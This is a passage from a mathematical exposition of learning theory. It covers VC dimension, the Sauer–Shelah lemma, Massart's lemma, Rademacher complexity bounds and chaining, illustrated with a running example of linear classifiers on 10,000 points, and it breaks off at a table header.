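A class with a single parameter can have infinite VC dimension. Let the classifier with parameter θ answer +1 if sin(θx) ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Take the points 2, 4, 8, …, 2^m, for any m, and give them any labels. Let b_i be 0 if the i-th label is +1 and 1 if it is −1, and let θ = πt, where t is the number with binary expansion 0.b_1b_2…b_m1. Multiplying t by 2^i shifts the binary point i places, so 2^i t is the sum of a whole number with last binary digit b_i and a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Then sin(2^i θ) is positive if the whole number is even and negative if it is odd, so the i-th point receives its chosen label. For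 the labels +1, −1, −1 on the points 2, 4 and 8, t is 0.0111 in binary, or 7/16, and the three sines are 0.38, −0.71 and −1.

The parameter acts as a memory, with one binary digit for each label. That requires unlimited precision. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d classifiers, so a finite class has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, and a computer that stores θ in 64 bits can shatter at most 64 points. (Mohri's slides state that sine classifiers shatter every finite set of points on the line, which is too strong. The sines at −1 and 1 have opposite signs, so no θ labels both points −1.)

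The gap between d and log₂|H| can also be arbitrarily large, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show with thresholds restricted to the points 1, …, N. There are N such thresholds, so the union bound gets worse as N grows, but d stays at 1.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Beyond d points, Γ(n) is smaller than 2^n by definition, though the definition allows it to be only one smaller. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a far stronger limit. If H has VC dimension d, then for every n

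Γ(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

The proof is by induction on n and works by removing one point. If d = 0, no point can receive both labels, so there is only one labelling and the bound is 1. If n = 1 and d ≥ 1, there are at most two labellings and the bound is 2. For the general case, take n points and the set T of labellings that H produces on them. Delete the last point. Each labelling in T leaves a shorter labelling of the first n − 1 points, and each shorter labelling comes from either one or two members of T. Let T′ be the set of all the shorter labellings, and let B contain those that come from two, because H can complete them with either label on the last point. Then

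|T| = |T′| + |B|.

For thresholds on three points, the set T of labellings is {−−−, +−−, ++−, +++}. Deleting the last point leaves three distinct labellings, −−, +− and ++. Only ++ can be extended with either label, so |T| = 3 + 1 = 4.

T′ cannot shatter more than d points, since H cannot, so by the induction hypothesis it has at most C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d) members. If B shatters some set of points, H shatters that set together with the deleted point, because every labelling in B can be extended with either label of the deleted point. So B shatters at most d − 1 points and has at most C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1) members. Adding the two bounds and using Pascal's rule, C(n−1, i) + C(n−1, i−1) = C(n, i), gives the lemma.

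Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same removal to prove the stronger statement that the number of labellings of a set of points is at most the number of its subsets that H shatters, counting the empty set. This also accounts for the binomial coefficients, because a set of n points has C(n, i) subsets of size i, and H shatters none with more than d points.

We can't improve the bound if we know only d. Thresholds produce n + 1 labellings and intervals produce 1 + n + n(n−1)/2, which are exactly the bounds for d = 1 and d = 2.

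A simpler form is more convenient in the error bounds. For n ≥ d ≥ 1,

Γ(n) ≤ (en/d)^d.

We multiply the i-th term of the sum by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1 because n ≥ d and i ≤ d. We then extend the sum to i = n, which only adds positive terms. The result is (n/d)^d Σ C(n, i)(d/n)^i, which equals (n/d)^d (1 + d/n)^n by the binomial theorem. Since 1 + t ≤ e^t, the last factor is at most e^d.

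### Exponential or polynomial, with nothing between

The growth function is therefore either 2^n for every n, when d is infinite, or at most a polynomial in n of degree d. No class has a growth function like 2^√n. If H shatters no set of some particular size, the polynomial bound applies. For example, if H cannot produce all eight labellings on any set of three points, then it produces at most 50,005,001 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings on 10,000 points.

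The error bound will depend on log Γ(n)/n. This ratio is log 2 for every n when d is infinite, and falls to zero at least as fast as d log(en/d)/n when d is finite.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated this dichotomy, with a slightly weaker polynomial, as the first theorem of their 1971 paper. They showed that the growth function is either 2^n for every n or at most n^r + 1, where r is the first sample size at which it falls below 2^n. In today's terms r is d + 1, so their exponent is one higher than necessary. For intervals, their bound is n³ + 1, while the true count is about n²/2. Their proof also removes one point, and before simplification it gives the sum of binomial coefficients up to d + 1. Some older papers call r the VC dimension, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses.

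Bottou's *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* traces the history. The 1968 note stated the result without proof, for lack of space. Richard Dudley reviewed the note favourably, and Vapnik later told Bottou that the review helped him and Chervonenkis get permission to publish the full paper. Norbert Sauer, who published the sharp bound in 1972, recalled that Paul Erdős had asked him the question on a visit to Calgary and that he found a proof within a few weeks. He did not remember where the question came from. Shelah's *A Combinatorial Problem* (1972), which is mainly about mathematical logic, gives the finite result in a single sentence that several mathematicians have reported trouble finding. Shelah credited the result to Micha Perles and himself, and added that Sauer had proved it later and independently.

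### The loss class has the same VC dimension

The gap between true and training error depends on the loss class, which has the same growth function and VC dimension as H.

Consider a classifier h in H and n fixed examples (x_i, y_i). Since y_i is known, the prediction h(x_i) determines whether h errs on example i, and vice versa. Distinct labellings of the inputs therefore correspond one to one with distinct patterns of errors. If H shatters d inputs, the loss class shatters the examples formed by attaching any labels to them.

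Conversely, if the loss class shatters a set of examples, then the examples have distinct inputs and H shatters those inputs. The inputs are distinct because two different examples with the same input must have different labels. Every classifier makes exactly one mistake on such a pair, so the loss class can't shatter a set that contains both.

### Counting labellings in the running example

Linear classifiers on 10 features have VC dimension d = 11. On n = 10,000 training points, they can produce at most (en/d)^d, or about e^86, distinct labellings, which is a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000, or about e^6931, possible ones.

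Linear classifiers are one of the few classes for which the exact count is available. If no 11 of the points lie on a common hyperplane, the number of labellings is

2 [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, 10) ].

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, lists several earlier proofs of this result, all variants of one that appears in the work of the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding points one at a time, whereas the proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma removes them. A new point splits a labelling into two exactly when some hyperplane that produces the labelling can pass through the point. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of these labellings is the count for the same number of points in one dimension fewer.

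With 11 points the formula gives all 2^11 labellings, as it should. With 22 points it gives exactly half of the 2^22 labellings, so a random labelling has an even chance of a perfect fit. With 100 points the fraction is about 3 in 10^17. Cover proposed two points per adjustable weight, twice the VC dimension, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

For 10,000 points the various counts compare as follows.

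| Count or bound | Natural logarithm |
| --- | --- |
| All labellings | 6,931 |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis, n^(d+1) + 1 | 110.5 |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis, binomial sum up to d + 1 | 90.5 |
| (en/d)^d | 85.9 |
| Sauer–Shelah, binomial sum up to d | 83.8 |
| Exact count for linear classifiers | 77.7 |

The lemma overstates the count by a factor of about 450, because its estimate grows like n^11 while the true count grows like n^10. The error bound depends on the logarithm of the count, which differs by about 8%. The same is true of the binomial sums from 1971 and 1972.

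Suppose that a learner knows the 10,000 inputs in advance, that some linear classifier labels them all correctly, and that the labels arrive one at a time. The learner predicts each label by majority vote among the labellings that are still possible. Every mistake rules out at least half of them, so, by the argument in Topics in Learning Theory, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that linear classifiers can produce on these inputs. With 10 features, the learner makes at most 112 mistakes in 10,000 predictions.

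## Assembling the sqrt(d log n / n) bound

The empirical complexity R̂_n(H) depends only on the labellings that H produces on the sample, and in the running example there are at most e^86 of them. The remaining step is to bound the complexity in terms of the number of labellings.

### Massart's lemma

Let A be a set of N vectors a = (a_1, …, a_n) whose entries are all −1 or +1, and let σ_1, …, σ_n be independent random signs. Then

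E max over a in A of (1/n) Σ σ_i a_i ≤ sqrt( 2 log N / n ).

Mohri credits the lemma to a paper that Pascal Massart published in 2000. To prove it, let M be the maximum of Σ σ_i a_i over A, and let s be any positive number. The exponential function is convex, so exp(s E M) ≤ E exp(sM) by Jensen's inequality. Now exp(sM) is the largest of the N positive numbers exp(s Σ σ_i a_i), so it is at most their sum:

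exp(s E M) ≤ Σ over a in A of E exp( s Σ σ_i a_i ).

Because the signs are independent, each mean on the right is a product of n factors. Each a_i is −1 or +1, so every factor equals (e^s + e^(−s))/2. This is at most exp(s²/2), as we can see by comparing the two power series term by term. The coefficients of s^(2k) are 1/(2k)! and 1/(2^k k!), and (2k)! is at least 2^k k!. Hence exp(s E M) ≤ N exp(ns²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

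E M ≤ (log N)/s + ns/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at s = sqrt(2 log N / n), where its two terms are equal and add up to sqrt(2n log N). Dividing by n proves the lemma.

Replacing the maximum by a sum is a form of union bound. Applying it to the exponentials adds only (log N)/s to the bound, whereas applying it directly to the absolute values of the sums would introduce a factor of N. A large s makes the largest exponential dominate the sum, so adding the others loosens the bound only slightly, but it also increases the term ns/2.

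The lemma is nearly exact for unrelated vectors. The million random guessers have a complexity of about 0.049 on 10,000 examples, and the lemma gives a bound of 0.053. Like the union bound, this bound can be much too large when many of the vectors are nearly identical.

For N vectors with arbitrary entries and length at most R, the same proof bounds the Rademacher complexity by R sqrt(2 log N)/n. Sign vectors are the case R = √n. If the complexity is defined with an absolute value around the sum, it equals the complexity of the vectors together with their negatives, so 2N replaces N in the bound. Sonoda and colleagues, who checked Massart's lemma in Lean, define both versions and prove how they are related, because the lemma bounds the version without the absolute value.

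### The theorem and the running example

H produces at most Γ(n) labellings on any n inputs, so the lemma bounds R̂_n(H) by sqrt(2 log Γ(n)/n) for every sample, and therefore bounds the mean R_n(H) by the same amount. Inserting the Sauer–Shelah bound Γ(n) ≤ (en/d)^d gives

R_n(H) ≤ sqrt( 2d log(en/d) / n ),

a form in which it also appears in the lecture slides by Rebeschini, *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*. Combining it with McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation completes the proof of the standard theorem. If H has VC dimension d and n ≥ d, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

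L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + sqrt( 2d log(en/d) / n ) + sqrt( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example, d = 11 and log(en/d) is 7.81. The complexity term is sqrt(2 × 11 × 7.81 / 10,000) = 0.131, the confidence term is 0.012, and the bound on the gap is 0.143. A linear classifier with a training error of 10% therefore has a true error of at most 24.3%, with probability at least 95%. If its training error is above 35.7%, the theorem does not guarantee that it does better than random guessing.

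Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the total only from 0.143 to 0.157. At δ = 0.05, splitting δ as before between this bound and Hoeffding's inequality for the best classifier in H shows that the true error of ERM is within 0.158 of L*.

The union bound over all classifiers that a computer can represent with 32-bit numbers gave 0.111, which is smaller than the VC bound of 0.143, although it depends on the number format. The VC argument reduces the logarithm of the count from 244 to 86, but symmetrisation doubles the bound, which has the same effect as multiplying the logarithm by four, to 344. The 32-bit count gives the smaller bound for every sample of more than about a thousand examples.

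### How many examples a given gap requires

To find the sample size that guarantees a gap of at most ε, we set the sum of the two terms equal to ε and solve for n. The equation has no exact solution in elementary functions because n appears both inside and outside the logarithm, but trial and error is quick. The results for d = 11 and δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| Guaranteed gap ε | Examples required | log(en/d) at that size |
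| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22,500 | 8.6 |
| 0.05 | 105,000 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 3,440,000 | 13.7 |

Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the required sample size by 4.7, compared with 4 for a single classifier. The proof requires the extra examples because the number of labellings grows with the sample, and each doubling of n adds at most d log 2 to its logarithm.

To see the general pattern, ignore the confidence term. The requirement is then

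n ≥ (2d/ε²) log(en/d).

So n/d is at least of order 1/ε², which makes log(n/d) roughly 2 log(1/ε) and the sample size of order (d/ε²) log(1/ε). The logarithm depends on n/d rather than n alone, so d appears only as a factor in front, and doubling d doubles the number of examples required.

An explicit formula takes a little care. Write u for en/d and a for 2e/ε², so that the requirement becomes u ≥ a log u. It is tempting to note that u must be at least a, put a inside the logarithm, and conclude that u = a log a is enough. That condition follows from the requirement but does not imply it. For ε = 0.05 it gives 67,600 examples, at which the complexity term is still 0.056. Vayatis and Azencott (1999), in *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds*, make this substitution when they invert a bound of their own, so the sample size they derive can be too small. Doubling it is enough: u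 = 2a log a always satisfies the requirement. In terms of n,

n ≥ (4d/ε²) log(2e/ε²)

keeps the complexity term below ε. For ε = 0.05 the formula gives 135,000 examples, while the exact solution without the confidence term is 88,000.

The log(1/ε) factor is an artifact of this proof. For the worst distribution, the sharp order of the sample size is d/ε², as Alon and colleagues recall.

### The 1971 inequality

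Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved a bound of the same order thirty years before Rademacher complexity entered learning theory. Their inequality, for n ≥ 2/ε², is

P( sup over h of |L(h) − L̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 Γ(2n) exp( −ε²n/8 ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a gap of at most

sqrt( (8/n) ( log Γ(2n) + log(4/δ) ) ).

In the running example, log Γ(2n) is at most 11 log(2en/11) = 93.6 and log(4/δ) is 4.4, so the bound is 0.280. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires 447,000 examples instead of 105,000. The slightly weaker polynomial in Vapnik and Chervonenkis would give a bound of 0.314 in the running example.

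The proof bounds the probability of a large gap directly. Suppose that some classifier has a gap of more than ε on the training sample, and pick one such classifier. The ghost sample is independent of that choice. Its error rate has a variance of at most 1/(4n), so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies more than ε/2 from the true error with probability at most 1/(nε²), which is at most one half when n ≥ 2/ε². With probability at least one half, then, the classifier's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. Hence

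P( some gap exceeds ε ) ≤ 2 P( some pair of error rates differs by more than ε/2 ).

Once the 2n examples are fixed, the only randomness left is which n of them form the training sample. H produces at most Γ(2n) labellings of these examples, so by a union bound it is enough to consider one labelling. Its errors occupy fixed places among the 2n examples, and we need the probability that a random split divides them unevenly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis omitted this calculation as "simple but long". The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* shorten it by using Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for draws without replacement. The error rates on the two halves differ by twice the distance between the training error and the average over all 2n examples. For them to differ by more than ε/2, that distance must exceed ε/4, which has probability at most 2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²) =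 2 exp(−ε²n/8). Multiplying by 2 for the ghost sample and by Γ(2n) for the union bound gives the inequality.

The simulations in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) still use this form as an intentionally conservative reference for linear classifiers, capping the reported error at 1. For 10 features and δ = 0.05, the cap applies to every sample of fewer than about 520 examples, even if the training error is zero.

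### Expectation first or tail first

Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi present both proofs in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2004). The modern proof uses the mean of Φ(S), whereas the 1971 proof works with the tail probability throughout. A fair comparison requires the two-sided version of the modern theorem, which gives 0.145 in the running example, about half the 0.280 from the 1971 proof.

Counting labellings of 2n points instead of n contributes little to this. It adds at most d log 2 = 7.6 to a logarithm of 86, which increases the bound by about 4%. The modern proof needs only n points because it bounds the ghost part and the training part separately. If it applied Massart's lemma to their difference, it would also need Γ(2n), and the complexity term would be 0.137 instead of 0.131.

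The confidence parameter δ adds less to the bound in the older proof here. There, log(4/δ) is under the same square root as the count and increases the bound by only about 2%, whereas the modern theorem adds a separate term of 0.012.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the step from ε to ε/2, which turns the 2 under the square root into an 8. That step is wasteful. The ghost sample's error rate has a standard deviation of at most 0.005, so there is no need to set aside half of 0.28 for its fluctuations. Lhaut, Sabourin and Segers (2021), in *Uniform concentration bounds for frequencies of rare events*, set aside only 1/sqrt(2n), the smallest amount for which Chebyshev's inequality still gives a probability of one half. Their bound is

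sqrt( 1/(2n) ) + sqrt( (2/n) ( log Γ(2n) + log(4/δ) ) ),

or 0.147 in the running example. With this repair the two proofs give almost the same number.

We can tighten the bound from the tail-first proof by using a larger ghost sample, since the sample is imaginary and can have any size. A ghost sample of 9n examples has an error rate much closer to the true error, so the comparison with it is less noisy. But we must then count labellings of 10n points, which raises the logarithm of the count from 94 to 111. Repeating the argument above with these sizes gives a bound of 0.087, well below both 0.143 and the 0.111 from counting 32-bit classifiers.

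The early literature contains the same trade-off. Vayatis and Azencott list the constant γ in the factor exp(−γnε²) for successive inequalities. It was 1/8 in 1971, 1/4 in Vapnik's 1982 book, and 1 in a 1993 paper by Parrondo and Van den Broeck. Devroye had already reached 2 in 1982 by counting labellings of n² points. This is the value in Hoeffding's inequality and the best possible for all distributions. Devroye's inequality gives 0.098 in the running example.

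Catoni, in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, considers an example with 1,000 training examples, VC dimension 10, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 0.2. The 1971 inequality bounds the true error by 0.94, and the modern theorem bounds it by 0.58. Catoni bounds a slightly different quantity, the error on the ghost sample, by 0.510 if the ghost sample is as large as the training sample and by 0.487 if it is four times as large. With samples of equal size, a more careful estimate of the variance lowers the bound to 0.453. His bounds are smaller partly because they take the size of the training error into account, and a classifier that errs 20% of the time has a less variable error rate than one that errs half the time.

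Neither order of proof is always better. Lhaut and colleagues compared the two for events confined to a region of small probability p, which contains only about np of the n examples. The tail-first proof needs an upper limit on this random number, while the expectation-first proof can average over it. For thresholds on a line with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the expectation-first bound was the smallest. For ordinary classification, the main advantage of the modern proof is that it uses R_n(H), which we can estimate from data or bound without counting labellings.

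### What each step loses

The table lists the steps of the modern proof, from the largest gap to the final 0.143, using the exact count for linear classifiers where available.

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDiarmid's inequality | Φ(S) | E Φ(S) + 0.012 | At most 0.012, of order 1/√n |
| Symmetrisation | E Φ(S) | R_n(H) | A constant factor, relative to the two-sided gap |
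| Massart's lemma | R_n(H) | sqrt(2 log(number of labellings)/n) = 0.125 | Can grow like sqrt(log n) |
| Worst-case inputs | Number of labellings of the actual sample | Γ(n) | None for linear classifiers if no 11 points share a hyperplane; can be large for other data |
| Sauer–Shelah lemma | log Γ(n) = 77.7 | d log(en/d) = 85.9, so 0.125 becomes 0.131 | 5% here; can grow like sqrt(log n) for other classes |

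The Sauer–Shelah bound becomes increasingly loose as n grows if the number of labelings a class can produce stops increasing. One example is the class of 2^11 classifiers that label 11 fixed points in every possible way and answer −1 everywhere else. Its VC dimension is 11, and the logarithm of its growth function is at most about 7.6, but the lemma's bound on this logarithm is 85.9 at n = 10,000 and keeps increasing with n. At that sample size, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity by 0.039 using the true number of labelings and by 0.131 using the Sauer–Shelah bound.

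For linear classifiers, the number of labellings does keep increasing with n, and Sauer's lemma overstates its logarithm by about a tenth however large n is. Only Massart's lemma can then make the bound too large by a factor that grows with n, as it does for threshold classifiers on a line. These produce n + 1 labellings, so Massart's lemma bounds their Rademacher complexity by 0.043 at n = 10,000. We can also calculate the complexity directly, because the best threshold's average fit to random labels depends only on the average highest point of an n-step random walk. The complexity is about 1.6/√n, or 0.016 at n = 10,000, so the lemma's bound is too high by a factor of 2.7. At a million points the factor is 3.3.

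## Where the logarithm comes from and how chaining removes it

Threshold classifiers on a line are simple enough to solve exactly, so we can see what Massart's lemma misses.

### Thresholds and the random walk

Take n distinct points on a line and the threshold that labels the leftmost k of them +1 and the rest −1. Let S_k be the sum of the first k random signs. The sequence S_0, S_1, …, S_n is a random walk, which starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each point. For this threshold,

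Σ σ_i h(x_i) = S_k − (S_n − S_k) = 2S_k − S_n.

The best threshold corresponds to the k at which the walk is highest. Since S_n has mean zero, R_n(H) = 2 E M_n / n, where M_n is the walk's maximum.

The reflection principle gives the mean of M_n. Take a walk that reaches height r but ends below it, and reverse every step after it first reaches r. The new walk ends as far above r as the old one ended below. This pairs the walks that reach r and end below it with the walks that end above it, so

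P(M_n ≥ r) = P(S_n ≥ r) + P(S_n > r).

Adding this up over r = 1, 2, 3, … gives E M_n = E|S_n| − P(S_n > 0). The first term is about sqrt(2n/π) and the second is about one half, so

R_n(H) ≈ 2 sqrt(2/(πn)) − 1/n ≈ 1.6/√n.

There is no logarithm. Massart's lemma, applied to the n + 1 labellings, gives sqrt(2 log(n+1)/n).

| n | Exact complexity | Massart's lemma | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
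| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.118 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0053 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000074 | 4.7 |

The gap arises because many of the labellings are nearly identical. Neighbouring thresholds differ on a single point, so their sums differ by 2, whereas the sums are typically of size √n. The thresholds fit random labels about as well as the lemma allows for four labellings, however large n is.

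The same logarithm appears when one proves the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem in this way. *High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) obtains an error of order sqrt(log(n+1)/n) for the estimated distribution function and notes that the logarithm is unnecessary. With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the Rademacher bound on that error is 0.057 with Massart's lemma and 0.030 with the exact complexity. Massart's 1990 inequality gives 0.014, so about half of the 0.030 comes from using symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality.

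### Distances between labellings

To account for near-duplicates, we measure the distance between two labellings of the n inputs as the fraction of inputs on which they differ. A set of representatives is an ε-cover if every labelling that H produces lies within ε of one of them, and the covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover.

One threshold can represent all the thresholds up to εn points to its left and right. With ε = 0.01, 50 representatives are enough for a thousand points or a million, so the number of substantially different labellings does not grow with n, although the total number does.

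Every class of finite VC dimension has this property. The simplest proof uses random sampling. Suppose that H produces M labellings, each at distance more than ε from all the others, and draw m of the n inputs at random. Two of the labellings agree on all m draws with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so with m = (2/ε) log M the expected number of pairs that agree is below one half. Some choice of m inputs therefore keeps all M labellings distinct. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of those inputs, so

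M ≤ ( (2e/(εd)) log M )^d.

M appears on both sides, but the right-hand side grows only like a power of log M, so the inequality limits M. Solving it, Rebeschini obtains

M ≤ ( (10/ε) log(2e/ε) )^d.

A largest collection of labellings that are pairwise more than ε apart is also an ε-cover, because otherwise we could add a labelling it fails to cover. So N(ε) obeys the same bound, which no longer depends on n.

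Richard Dudley published a bound of this form in 1978. David Haussler removed the factor log(2e/ε) in 1995 and proved that

N(ε) ≤ (C/ε)^d

for a constant C that does not depend on H. *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) states the result with C = 4e², or about 30. The exponent d makes the comparison with ordinary geometry a close one, since the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a ball of radius 1 in d-dimensional space also grows like (1/ε)^d.

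The factor log(2e/ε) enters the sampling proof because all M labellings must differ from one another on the m random inputs, which requires m to grow with log M. Haussler's argument needs only enough inputs to narrow down the candidates. We pick one of the M labellings at random, reveal its labels on m − 1 random inputs, and consider its label on one more random input. If that label is +1 with probability p given the revealed labels, we define its uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two labellings drawn at random from the remaining candidates disagree on the new input.

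The VC dimension limits the average uncertainty of a label. Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had shown that a class of M labellings with VC dimension d contains at most dM pairs that differ on exactly one input. When all the other labels are known, a label can be uncertain only if changing it produces another member of the class. From these two facts Haussler deduced that the uncertainties of m labels, each given the other m − 1, add up to at most d on average. If the labels are put in random order, the last one therefore has an average uncertainty of at most d/m.

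The spacing between the labellings keeps the average uncertainty high. Two different candidates that agree on all the revealed inputs still differ on at least εn of the others, so they disagree on the new input with probability at least ε. The revealed labels sort the M labellings into at most (e(m−1)/d)^d groups. Averaging over the groups gives

d/m ≥ (ε/2) ( 1 − (e(m−1)/d)^d / M ).

Let m be 4d/ε, rounded up. The left-hand side is at most ε/4, so the bracket is at most one half, and M ≤ 2(4e/ε)^d. (If m exceeds n, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a smaller bound.) Haussler chose m more carefully and got the bound e(d+1)(2e/ε)^d. According to Alon and colleagues, Bernard Chazelle simplified the proof, and Andrey Kupavskii and Nikita Zhivotovskiy found a short one in 2020.

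### One cover is not enough

The obvious way to use a cover is to apply Massart's lemma to the representatives and add the error of the approximation. A labelling and its representative differ on at most εn inputs, by 2 on each, so replacing one with the other changes (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) by at most 2ε. Therefore

R_n(H) ≤ 2ε + sqrt( 2 log N(ε) / n ).

The first term must be of order sqrt(d/n) or less, so ε must be about that small. Haussler's bound then gives a log N(ε) of about (d/2) log(n/d), half of what the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives, so the complexity term falls by a factor of at most √2, however large n is. In the running example, with C = 4e², the best choice of ε is about 0.004 and gives a bound of 0.148, which is worse than the 0.131 from counting labellings.

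The term 2ε is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the random signs match the difference between a labelling and its representative on every input where the two differ. For a given labelling, the signs on those εn inputs mostly cancel, and their sum is of order sqrt(εn) rather than εn. But we need a bound for all labellings at once, so we have to bound another maximum, over the differences between labellings and their representatives. These differences are short vectors, so Massart's lemma gives a proportionally smaller bound. They also have near-duplicates, so we approximate them as well, and so on.

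### Chaining on a line

For thresholds, this procedure amounts to writing k in binary. Let n = 1,024 and let k be 700. Rounding k down to a multiple of 512, then of 256, 128, 64 and so on gives

512, 512, 640, 640, 672, 688, 696, 700, 700, 700.

Each number in the chain is either the same as the previous one or larger by the new step length. At level j the step length is n/2^j, and there are 2^(j−1) possible steps, plus the option of staying put. A step changes the labels of n/2^j points, so it is a vector of length 2 sqrt(n/2^j). Massart's lemma for short vectors bounds the mean of the best step at level j by

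(2 / 2^(j/2)) sqrt( 2 log(2^(j−1) + 1) / n ).

The number of possible steps doubles with each level, but the bound depends on it only through the square root of its logarithm, which grows like √j at level j, while the length of a step shrinks by a factor of √2 per level. In units of 1/√n, levels 1 to 4 contribute 1.67, 1.48, 1.27 and 1.05, and level 20 contributes 0.01. The series sums to 9.0, so when n is a power of two, the complexity is at most 9.0/√n, plus 2/n for the one labelling with k = n.

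The bound no longer contains a logarithm, but at 9.0 it is still more than five times the true value of 1.6. It is loose because chaining adds up the best step at every level, and no single threshold gives the best step at all of them.

### The general argument

For any class of VC dimension d, let H_k be a cover at distance 4^(−k), with at most (4e² · 4^k)^d members. Once 4^(−k) is at most 1/n, H_k must contain every labelling that H produces, because two different labellings are at least 1/n apart. Start from a labelling v in this finest cover. Replace it by the nearest member of the next coarser cover, replace that by the nearest member of the one before, and stop at some cover H_K. This gives a chain v_K, v_(K+1), …, v and the identity

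v = v_K + (v_(K+1) − v_K) + (v_(K+2) − v_(K+1)) + …

As in symmetrisation, we can bound the supremum of each term separately.

- The first term v_K is one of |H_K| sign vectors. Massart's lemma bounds its contribution by sqrt(2 log|H_K| / n).
- The difference v_k − v_(k−1) depends only on v_k, so it has at most |H_k| possible values. Its entries are 0 or ±2, and at most n/4^(k−1) of them are not zero, so its length is at most 4√n/2^k. Its contribution is at most (4/2^k) sqrt(2 log|H_k| / n).

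Since log|H_k| is at most d(3.39 + 1.39k), the k-th difference contributes at most

(4/2^k) sqrt( 2(3.39 + 1.39k) ) · sqrt(d/n).

The factor 1/2^k shrinks faster than the square root grows, so the series converges and R_n(H) ≤ C sqrt(d/n), where C depends on neither n nor d. Zhang (2026) gives a compact version of this proof in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*.

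The value of C depends on where the chain starts.

| Coarsest cover | C |
| --- | --- |
| A single labelling | 13.9 |
| Distance 1/4 | 10.8 |
| Distance 1/16 | 7.7 |
| Distance 1/64 | 6.1 |
| Distance 1/1,024 | 5.2 |
| Distance 1/16,384 | 5.3 |

The bound is smaller if we apply Massart's lemma once at a fine scale and use the chain only for the small corrections. If the chain begins at a coarse cover, its first steps are nearly as long as the labellings themselves, and the logarithms of the coarse covers' sizes are not much smaller than that of the cover at 1/1,024. Starting at 1/1,024, the first term is 4.54 and the corrections add 0.64 in total.

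Textbooks usually write the sum as an integral. The root-mean-square distance between two vectors is the square root of the average squared difference between their entries, which for two labellings is twice the square root of the fraction on which they differ. Let N_2(ν) be the covering number at root-mean-square distance ν. Rebeschini's version of Dudley's integral, for labellings with entries ±1, is

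R̂_n(H) ≤ inf over ε of { 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ from ε to 1/2 of sqrt( log N_2(ν) ) dν }.

The integral adds up the contributions of all scales from ε to 1/2, and the term 4ε accounts for the error from stopping the chain early. For a class of finite VC dimension we can set ε to 0, because sqrt(log N_2(ν)) grows only like sqrt(log(1/ν)) as ν shrinks, which has a finite integral down to ν = 0.

### Who removed the logarithm

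Adding the confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality gives the bound without a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + C sqrt(d/n) + sqrt( log(1/δ)/(2n) ).

The number of examples that guarantees a gap of at most ε is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Alon and colleagues credit this result to Dudley's chaining method, Haussler's covering bound and Michel Talagrand's 1994 bounds on empirical processes, used together. Zhang's proof uses McDiarmid's inequality instead of Talagrand's bounds.

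Haussler's bound is not essential either, because Dudley's weaker covering bound gives the same order, as Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) point out in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. Dudley's extra factor adds only about d log k to log|H_k|, so the series still converges. In the chain above, replacing Haussler's bound with Rebeschini's version of Dudley's bound raises C from 5.2 to 5.4. Any cover whose size does not depend on n and grows like a power of 1/ε removes the logarithm from the standard theorem if we use it at many scales.

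Bartlett and Mendelson state the log-free theorem with an unspecified constant and attribute the proof to Dudley's integral and Haussler's covering numbers. Their printed statement has δ in the probability but not in the bound. This cannot be right, because a class with a single classifier has d = 0, and the bound would imply that its training error is never below its true error. They also show that d can be the VC dimension of H on the sample alone, which may be smaller than its VC dimension on all inputs.

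### The constants

A bound without the logarithm improves on the standard theorem only if its constant C is smaller than sqrt(2 log(en/d)), which takes the place of C in the standard theorem. This factor grows very slowly with n. It is 3.95 in the running example, 5.4 with a million examples per unit of VC dimension, and 7.6 with a trillion.

Published constants do not come close. Mathiasen and colleagues tracked the constants in a textbook proof by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi and obtained C = 60. Rebeschini's integral with the cover of size (4e²/ε)^d gives C = 17. The table compares both with the chain that starts at distance 1/1,024. Its sample sizes include the confidence term, with d = 11 and δ = 0.05.

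| Bound on R_n(H) | C | Running example | Examples for a gap of 0.05 | Beats the standard theorem when n/d exceeds |
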